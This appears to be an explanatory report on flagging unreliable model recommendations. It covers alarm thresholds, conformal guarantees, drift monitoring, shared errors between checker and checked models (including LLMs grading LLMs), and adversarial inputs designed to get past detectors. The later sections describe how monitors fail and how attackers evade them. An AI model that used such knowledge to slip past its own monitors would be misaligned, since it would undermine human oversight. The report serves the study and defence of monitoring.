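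Support also shrinks quickly over a full course of treatment. If doctors gave the recommended dose half of the time at each of 14 steps, independently, only one patient in 16,384 would receive the whole recommended course. Each dose could pass a check for support even though almost no patient had received them all.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another criticism from 2019, that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die, so common treatments have poor results, and a rare treatment with a few lucky survivors can look better. In its charts of recommended doses, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) gives treatments that never occur in the records their own color, so that readers do not confuse them with treatments the system rejects.

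In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly recommends doses. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues assessed its safety against four defined hazards. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* study summary, researchers then tested the system on patient data shown to off-duty doctors, and planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the planned measures, which include whether doctors found a dose appropriate and whether they would intervene if a machine gave it automatically.

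None of these later studies was designed to show whether more patients survive. The bedside study's trial registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), retrieved in June 2026, listed the study's status as "unknown" and had not been updated since February 2023. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on using AI to manage fluids in sepsis still comes from past records, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

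### Does the flag protect bad habits?

A detector trained on past decisions will flag any real innovation. If doctors have always given too much of a drug, the detector will flag the lower dose that would help. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) says that recommendations must be close enough to existing practice to seem safe but different enough to improve care.

A recommender can often improve on past practice without leaving it, because doctors vary and it can choose the best of several common treatments. In one of the 2018 tests of BCQ, the recorded expert acted at random 30% of the time, and its other actions were noisy. BCQ did much better than this expert while staying close to the recorded actions.

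Experts may also have good reasons for avoiding an action. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of moderators who always remove certain posts because they are confident that the posts do harm. For such cases, it proposes training the system as if the action that experts never chose would have turned out badly. This assumption is reasonable when experts know the results of the alternative, but not when they are following an untested custom. It would be hard to justify for sepsis, since the AI Clinician's developers began with evidence that current dosing is suboptimal and probably harms some patients.

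The better reply to the objection is that low support only prevents the records from settling the question, and a trial still could. Random assignment guarantees overlap among a trial's patients because each has a known chance of receiving each treatment. But trials are expensive. A trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25% to 20%. The AI Clinician has 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, so researchers could test only a few of them.

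Flagged recommendations with high estimated values are natural candidates for further study, but many of those values will be high only by luck, as when a rarely used dose has no deaths among 12 patients. Researchers would also need medical reasons to expect a benefit. The objection is right about a system that silently discards flagged recommendations, because nobody learns that there was an untested treatment to consider.

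## Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be to raise a flag, whether the score measures novelty, likely error or lack of support. This choice is hardest when the cases worth flagging are rare.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

Suppose a detector should flag 100 of 10,000 cases. At a lax threshold, it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, so most of its flags (495 of 590) are false alarms.

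| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (95% caught, 5% false alarms) | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| Strict (60% caught, 0.5% false alarms) | 60 | about 50 | 40 | 55% |

*Illustrative figures.*

The strict threshold avoids about 445 needless reviews but misses 35 more bad cases. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a bad case than to do a needless review.

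Bad cases can be even rarer. In the mammogram collection studied in *Technical outlier detection via convolutional variational autoencoder for the ADMANI breast mammogram* (2023), about 0.5% of the images were outliers. At that rate, only 9% of the flags at the lax threshold would be correct. Frequent scoring also increases the number of false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a paper on monitoring equipment, sets a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which for readings taken every ten seconds means a false alarm about every three hours.

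AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. It also includes performance at thresholds too lax to use. Suppose detector A gives 60 of the 100 bad cases higher scores than any normal case, and scores the other 40 no differently from normal ones. Detector B spreads the scores of all 100 evenly across the top 40% of normal scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but A can catch 60 bad cases with no false alarms, while B raises about 2,400 false alarms to catch as many.

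*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32. Average precision summarizes the share of flags that are correct across different thresholds, and is closely related to the area under the precision-recall curve.

However, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no reason to call AUROC misleading, because it was never meant to measure precision or costs. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is not generally better than AUROC for rare problems, and that it can favor improvements for groups in which the problem is more common. A developer choosing a threshold can avoid this dispute by counting the correct flags, false alarms and misses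 expected at the rate of bad cases in actual use. Test sets often have a very different rate. For example, *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) used equal numbers of normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases.

### Weighing a review against an error

If a developer can put a cost on reviews and errors, **Chow's rule**, named after a 1970 paper, gives the threshold:

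flag if chance of error > cost of review ÷ cost of an uncaught error

Suppose a review costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $200. The threshold is a 5% chance of error (10 ÷ 200). Accepting a recommendation with a 3% chance of error costs $6 on average, which is less than a review. With an 8% chance, it costs $16, so a review is worthwhile.

This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, a review prevents an average loss of 0.8 × $200 × the chance of error, and the threshold rises to 6.25%. The work on jointly trained rejectors applies the same rule through its penalty for rejection, with the cost of an error set to 1.

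Chow's rule needs a chance of error, and a suspicion score may not be one. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated an overconfident model that ranked its answers as well as the other model did, but gave 96% confidence to an answer with a 40% chance of error. That answer's apparent chance of error is 4%, so Chow's rule would accept it, at an average cost of $80. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when probability estimates are far off.

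The developer can correct for this by grouping held-out cases by score and counting the errors in each group. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case is on, so the estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. With a threshold of 5%, for example, the decision is the same whether the chance of error is 20% or 60%.

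The consequences of errors and false alarms can be harder to estimate than their probabilities. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where it is hard to assign meaningful values to these consequences. Developers in this position can instead set a limit on false alarms or on errors among accepted answers.

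### A limit on false alarms

A **conformal p-value** shows how unusual a case's score is compared with the scores of normal cases. The method works with any detector:

1. Use the trained detector to score a calibration set of *n* normal cases.
2. Score the new case.
3. Count the calibration cases with scores at least as suspicious as the new one.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) ÷ (n + 1).
5. Flag the case if *p* is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

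If 4 of 999 calibration cases are at least as suspicious as the new one, *p* is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag the case.

The calculation is valid because a new normal case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the five most suspicious. This requires only that the new case and the calibration cases are **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. The calculation holds even if the scores don't follow a normal distribution or the detector works poorly.

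The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. If the scores were random numbers, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would stay within the limit and still miss 95% of bad cases. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of flags that are false, which is 84% at the lax threshold in the first example.

The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer usually has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give a formula for how much the true false-alarm rate can vary between sets. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 0.5%, the true rate is between about 0.16% and 1.0% for 95% of calibration sets. With a target of 10%, it can exceed 15% if there are only 100 calibration cases, but is very unlikely to exceed 12% if there are 1,600.

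Bates and colleagues also correct for unlucky calibration sets by raising the p-values so they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Fewer cases then fall below the cutoff, so the detector misses more recommendations that should not be trusted.

Outliers hidden in the calibration set have a similar effect. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), they usually make p-values too high. If five of the 999 calibration cases are extreme outliers, a new case less suspicious than those five has a p-value of at least 0.006, so a detector with a cutoff of 0.005 cannot flag it.

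### A limit on the share of false flags

When a detector scores many cases together, a developer can limit the share of its flags that are false. Suppose it scores 1,000 scans. With a p-value cutoff of 0.005, about five normal scans at most would fall below the cutoff by chance. If 50 scans fall below it, roughly 10% of the flags are false at most. If only 20 do, the share could be 25%, so the cutoff has to be stricter. The **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** finds the highest cutoff that satisfies:

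(number of cases × cutoff) ÷ number of cases flagged ≤ target share of false flags

Conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new case looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the average share of false flags below the target despite this dependence.

Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's combination test, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When a large batch has three times as many cases as the calibration set, the test gives false alarms for 20.5% of normal batches when it is meant to give them for 5%.

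The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may flag nothing if the calibration set is too small. With 999 calibration cases, no p-value can be below 0.001. Among 10,000 new cases, a cutoff of 0.001 could produce about ten false flags, so keeping false flags to 10% of all flags requires at least 100 cases that are more suspicious than every calibration case. With 9,999 calibration cases, ten such cases would be enough.

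The 10% limit applies to the average across batches, so in some batches far more than 10% of flags can be false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the work of Bates and colleagues with upper bounds on the actual share of false flags in a batch. These bounds hold for all cutoffs at once.

### A limit on errors among accepted answers

People who act on recommendations may care more about the error rate among the ones the detector accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit this rate with a method called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. The method needs a classifier, a confidence score and a set of labeled cases not used for training. The developer chooses a target error rate and an acceptable chance *δ* that the guarantee fails.

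The method tries a threshold and counts the errors among accepted cases. The observed error rate might be low by luck, so it computes an upper bound *b* from:

chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were *b* = δ ÷ number of thresholds tried

If *b* is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each attempt halves the range, so 5,000 cases require only 13 attempts.

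Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this with softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 others to check it. The classifier's error rate on all images was about 6.5%, and *δ* was 0.1%.

| Target error rate | Share of images answered | Error rate on the other images | Published bound | Bound recalculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 0.9% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
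| 2% | 85% | 1.5% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 96% | 4.9% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

*Selected results from Geifman and El-Yaniv. The last column applies their formula to the error counts that their figures imply.*

The error rates met every target, but the published bounds are too low for the stated 99.9% confidence. At the 1% target, the classifier made about 31 errors in 3,911 answers on the images used to set the threshold, for which the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. A valid guarantee of 1% would require accepting fewer images. The paper's main claim is a guaranteed 2% error rate on almost 60% of ImageNet images, counting an answer as right if the true label is among the classifier's top five. That claim relies on the same procedure, so its bound also needs checking.

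Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the average over accepted answers, so answers about one group of cases may be much worse. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will answer many cases. If confidence predicts errors poorly, the classifier may have to reject almost every case to meet the bound.

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted answers. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. This makes guarantees harder to prove. For example, the guarantee in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from how little the chosen threshold changes when the calibration data changes slightly.

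### When normal cases change

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration set. Suppose normal cases have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises each of these scores by 0.5, the rate rises to 12.6%. In the example with 9,900 normal cases, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,250. If the scores fall by 0.5 instead, the false-alarm rate drops to 1.6%. This lower rate can be misleading, because the detector misses more bad cases if their scores have fallen too.

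With the same rise of 0.5, the limit on the share of false flags no longer holds. A p-value cutoff of 0.005 would flag about 19 of 1,000 normal scans, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would still allow for only five.

The error rate among accepted answers can exceed its limit because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of the blurry photos it accepts and 1% of the sharp ones. If blurry photos increase from 5% to 30% of accepted cases, the error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7%, although the classifier is as accurate as before on both kinds.

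The right answers can also change while the cases stay the same. If apartment prices fell by a third, a formula fitted to old sales would overestimate the prices of ordinary apartments, but a novelty detector's p-values would not change. Chow's rule would also fail, because it would use chances of error estimated from the old market.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the mix of cases has changed, a developer can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current ones. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can estimate the weights. If a kind of case is now three times as common as before, each calibration case of that kind gets a weight of 3. The p-value becomes:

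p = (weights of calibration cases at least as suspicious + new case's weight) ÷ (all calibration weights + new case's weight)

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this can leave a detector unable to flag anything. Suppose ten of the 999 calibration cases have a weight of 50 and the others have almost none, so that the calibration set is effectively ten cases. A new case with a weight of 50 then has a p-value of at least 50 ÷ 550, or about 0.09, however suspicious it is.

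In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests on nine datasets, with a 10% limit on false flags, the weighted method caught no outliers on five. One of the five was a breast cancer dataset with 178 training cases, on which unweighted p-values had caught 28% of outliers. Hennhöfer and Preisach then replaced the count of more suspicious cases with a smooth curve fitted to the weighted scores. This version caught 35% of outliers on the breast cancer dataset and between 12% and 42% across the five. Its average share of false flags exceeded 10% on only one of the nine datasets, at 11.2%. However, the curve has to estimate how common scores are above the highest one in the calibration set, so the guarantee becomes approximate instead of exact.

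Limits on error rates can use the same weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more calibration data and that capping them usually biases the estimate. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of cases missing from the calibration set, or for changes in which answers are right.

### Detecting drift

A developer therefore also needs to know when reweighting has failed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors the whole stream of cases with a running bet. Once the true answer to a case is known, it computes a p-value for the prediction, which is low if the error is unusually large. A simple version of the bet starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p for each case. Without drift, p-values average 0.5, so the stake doesn't grow on average. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and thirteen in a row would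 multiply it by 125. Without drift, the chance that the stake reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

WATCH runs a second bet on whether the inputs have changed. If that bet grows, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration set and raises an alarm only if the errors remain unusual. An alarm without a change in the inputs suggests the right answers have changed.

In tests on medical spending, bike rental and superconductor data, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, respectively. A method that tracked the error rate of prediction intervals, with a comparable limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803 cases. An unweighted version of the bet was about as fast as WATCH but raised more unnecessary alarms. For example, when some test photos became slightly brighter, the unweighted version raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

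The proof in early versions of the paper omitted the condition that each new case must not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected this and say that their experiments are unaffected. A bigger practical limitation is that the method needs true answers, so if a sale price takes three months to arrive, the evidence of drift is also delayed by three months.

An alarm about the stream doesn't identify which cases to flag. After an alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions made by language models, switches to the stricter of two thresholds, so the alarm can only make the system more cautious. One threshold is set on familiar data and the other on deliberately different data. The paper says that no guarantee is possible for unseen changes, and reports how often errors exceeded the limit in tests.

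### Learning from checked cases

People who check a deployed system's cases can find examples of the outliers it actually receives, which the original calibration set lacked. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses these checks to limit misses. A person checks every flagged case and a random 20% of unflagged ones. Each outlier found in the random checks counts five times, because it represents about five that the detector missed. ASAT then uses the most lenient threshold that keeps an upper bound on the miss rate below 5%. It also retrains the scoring function as people find more outliers. The earlier *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) changed only the threshold.

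With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, standard thresholds that accept 95% of normal images can miss 32% to 91% of outliers. ASAT kept the miss rate below 5% as long as the kind of outlier stayed the same. At first it had to flag every image, because it had too few outliers to estimate the miss rate. When the outliers became harder to detect, the miss rate rose above 5% until ASAT adapted. Estimating the rate from only recent cases helped ASAT adapt faster but left it with less data, so it accepted fewer normal images.

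The proof covers only unchanging outliers and a more cautious version of the method. In the experiments, Yamada and colleagues used a faster version and tuned the constants in its bound. Outliers made up 20% of the cases in the main tests. In the example with 100 bad cases in 10,000, the lax threshold leaves 9,410 cases unflagged, five of them bad. Checking 20% of the unflagged cases takes about 1,880 reviews and finds, on average, one of the five bad ones.

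*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also uses random checks, to keep a running upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers. Recalibrating on recent cases that nobody has checked would save labor, but it can make the detector miss faults. If a fault makes 10% of cases abnormal, a threshold reset every week to flag the top 5% would rise until it missed at least half of the abnormal cases.

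## How detectors fail: unforeseen cases, shared errors and deliberate deception

A better threshold can't help when a detector's scores don't separate the cases it should flag from the rest. This can happen because nobody foresaw that kind of outlier, because the detector and the recommender tend to fail on the same cases, or because someone designed an input to get past the detector.

### Why no detector works for every outlier

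A detector fitted to normal cases has the same training data whatever outliers it later receives. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) show that this limits what any training method can achieve. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection **learnable** if some training method produces detectors that approach the best achievable results as the number of normal training cases grows. The same method must do this for every pairing of normal cases and outliers that might occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, proves that no such method exists if every pairing is possible, whether results are measured by error rate or by AUROC.

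Overlap between normal cases and outliers is enough to cause detector errors. Suppose 4% of normal apartments and 20% of outliers have exactly the same features. Flagging apartments with these features raises false alarms on 4% of normal cases, while accepting them misses 20% of outliers. No detector that uses only these features can avoid both kinds of error.

The better choice also depends on how common outliers are. If they make up 1% of all cases, accepting the layout causes errors on 0.2% of cases and flagging it causes errors on about 4%. If they make up half, accepting it causes errors on 10% and flagging it on 2%. The normal training data contains no information about the share of outliers, so no training method can lead to the right choice in both situations.

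Learning can fail even if no outlier has the same features as a normal case, because any finite training set leaves gaps. If the training set includes apartments of 700 and 710 square feet, the outliers might all measure 705. Fang and colleagues proved this kind of failure for detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures by showing that the failure remains even if the detector can be as complex as necessary and training can use as many cases as it turns out to need.

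Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make learning possible.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? | Can developers know in advance how many cases are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between normal cases and outliers | Yes | Yes, if the range of normal cases has a known limit |
| A smooth density for normal cases or for outliers | Yes | Yes, if the range of normal cases has a known limit |
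| Everything between two normal cases is also normal | No, with two or more features | No |
| The same, and normal cases have a continuous density | Yes | No |

*Results from Garov and Chaudhuri.*

The minimum distance is the easiest assumption to understand. If every outlier differs from every possible normal apartment by more than 50 square feet, a detector can accept any apartment within 50 square feet of one in its training data. This detector never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data covers more of the range of normal sizes. Ten apartments with evenly spaced sizes can cover a range of 1,000 square feet. But with ten features that each need ten values, covering every combination takes at least 10 billion cases, so the guarantee may be useless in practice.

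Fang and colleagues proved that learning is also possible when the number of possible cases is finite, no case is both normal and an outlier, and the detector is flexible enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible small photos made of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. No training set could cover more than a tiny part of them.

These are worst-case results, and detectors often do better in tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the usual benchmarks may have helpful properties, such as a clear distance between normal cases and outliers. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images whose labels and styles clearly differ from the normal ones, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A developer therefore has to decide which outliers are plausible, and a detector that does well on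 those may still fail on others.

### Guarantees from unlabeled new cases

Developers can get a different kind of guarantee if they have unlabeled examples of the new cases. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, study PQ learning, in which a system has labeled cases from a familiar source and unlabeled cases from a new one, and can reject any case. The two sources can differ in any way, and *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) allows an adversary to choose the new source.

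*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes the guarantee of the original method, which Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. Under several assumptions, the method is very likely to keep the rejection rate on familiar cases below a certain value and the error rate on new cases below twice that value. If the value is 5%, the limits are 5% and 10%.

Rejections of new cases have no such limit, so a system that receives only unfamiliar cases might reject all of them. The guarantee also requires the rule that connects cases to right answers to stay the same, so a general fall in apartment prices would break it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee covering arbitrary changes in the cases requires either assumptions about their structure or a system that sometimes declines to act.

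### When the detector misses the same cases

The share of cases with an uncaught error is:

uncaught errors = recommender's error rate × share of its errors that the detector misses

In a hypothetical example, a recommender is wrong in 5% of cases and a detector misses 10% of these errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.5% of cases. If the same cases are hard for both models, the detector might instead miss 60% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 3% of cases. A developer who measured the 10% miss rate on artificial outliers or on another model's mistakes could therefore expect only a sixth of the uncaught errors that actually occur.

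Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In **N-version programming**, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer or stops if the answers differ. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

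Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million more and compared its results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

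The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the 126 that independent failures would produce. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

According to the paper's tables, an average program failed on 702 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on 13. Comparing two programs' answers would therefore have left at most 13 failures uncaught instead of 702, and fewer if the two gave different wrong answers. This is a large improvement, but only 0.4 failures would have gone uncaught if the programs had failed independently.

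Some programs gave no protection against another program's failures because they failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a California program failed on all 323, although the California program failed on less than 0.1% of tests overall. The shared faults came from subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results after rounding. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line.

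The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N-version programming has recently attracted new interest because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

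### Language models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The questions came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
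| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

*Averages over pairs of models, from Kim and colleagues.*

These figures matter when one model checks another by answering the same question. If both models are wrong on 100 questions from HELM, a typical pair gives the same answer on 60 of them, so the comparison misses those 60 errors. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

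The agreement rate is only part of a detector's miss rate, because it excludes questions that only one model gets wrong. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when both models choose the same wrong answer, the checker misses the error regardless of why they agree.

More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A more accurate checker should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the recommender's.

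### Which kinds of separation help

Some evidence supports using a detector from a different developer or with a different architecture, but the measured benefit is modest. After adjusting for differences such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. On HELM, the difference for a shared company was 2.2 points. Even with different companies and architectures, two models of average accuracy on Hugging Face gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, three times the rate expected by chance.

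Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Knight and Leveson's tables suggest a similarly small benefit from using separate organizations. Pairs of programs from different universities failed together on about 11 tests in a million, compared with about 15 for pairs from the same university. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only two universities and a few programs accounted for most of the shared failures.

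Neither study isolated the effect of different training data or different input features. Different features should help when they reveal the recommender's errors, as the bedroom count can for the two-feature price formula. Different training data might help if the recommender's errors come from gaps or myths in its own data, but not if the detector's data has the same gaps or myths. Bitterwolf and colleagues got better average results by combining a separate outlier classifier with the recommender's confidence, but they did not measure how many errors the two shared.

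No form of separation ensures that a detector's errors are independent of the recommender's, so a developer has to measure how often the detector misses the recommender's errors. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone using one model to grade another check each pairing against known answers.

### Robust detection and robust classification

Published detectors have often failed against adversaries who knew about them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this.

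Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust for a given image at a distance *ε*. This means that the system labels the original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that labels all versions within *ε*/2 correctly without rejecting any of them. The new classifier works as follows:

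1. Run the original system on the image, and use its label if it accepts the image.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within *ε*/2 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so the system must have labeled it correctly. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect eight errors can correct four.

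The search would take far too long with a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. But the search requires no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. If so, a claim of very robust detection is as surprising as a claim of very robust classification at half the distance. The argument would weaken if researchers found a way to make classifiers more robust by using much more computation on each image.

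Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The developers of one CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixel values. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The developers had either made a major, unreported breakthrough in classification or overstated their results. Tramèr considers overstatement more likely, mainly because most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to them.

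Tramèr also proved the reverse of the theorem, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector robust at *ε*, again with a slow search. Being able to reject images therefore lets a system withstand changes twice as large, though it may also reject some unaltered images. Both proofs require a proper measure of distance between inputs, so they do not directly cover attacks such as a sticker placed over part of an image.

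### Detectors with proven bounds

Some detectors have a mathematical proof covering every alteration up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has tried. Such proofs are possible when the classifier's outputs cannot change too quickly as the image changes. A classifier's **margin** is the gap between its highest output and its second highest. Suppose a change of size 1 can alter the margin by at most 2, and the detector must cover changes up to 0.5. An attack that switches the label must pass through a tie, where the margin is 0, so it can end with a margin of at most 1. A detector that flags every image with a margin of 1 or less will catch every such attack, but also flag normal images with small margins.

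Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built detectors on this principle in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. When the network was designed to have a known limit on how fast its outputs change, the proof covered 100% of successful attacks within the stated size. However, such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones.

No useful overall limit is known for ordinary networks, so the researchers estimate one near each image. If the estimate is too low, the proof does not apply. In a test on a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack within the stated size, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. An adversary might find other attacks that the detectors would miss.

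False alarms can make this protection impractical. For changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one detector flagged 93.6% of normal images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each value by less than 0.01. Training the classifier to withstand attacks reduced the false alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Results were better for smaller changes. On an ImageNet classifier with a limit of 0.1, the method caught all the attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.6%, while an existing detector without a proof caught 89.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 11.2%.

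Earlier proofs fit Tramèr's theorem closely. He compared a classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 to a detector with a proven accuracy of 37% against changes twice as large. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues improved the balance between ordinary and proven accuracy by giving a classifier several "abstain" labels instead of one.

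An adversary can also alter an outlier so that it looks normal. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, protect against this with a separate binary classifier. They combine its output *q*, the probability that a case is normal, with the recommender's confidence in the same way as in the formula for Outlier Exposure. Even if an attack raises the recommender's own confidence to 100%, the combined confidence cannot exceed:

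q + (1 − q) ÷ K

where *K* is the number of labels. To find the highest *q* that an attack could produce, the method calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the binary classifier could take if every pixel changed by up to a fixed amount. If that *q* is 0.1 and there are ten labels, the combined confidence stays at or below 0.19.

The proof covers only the small binary classifier, so the recommender can be any network and loses almost no accuracy. An earlier method designed to provide a proof for the whole classifier reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the bound is useful only if *q* is low before any alteration, and *q* might already be high for an unforeseen kind of outlier.

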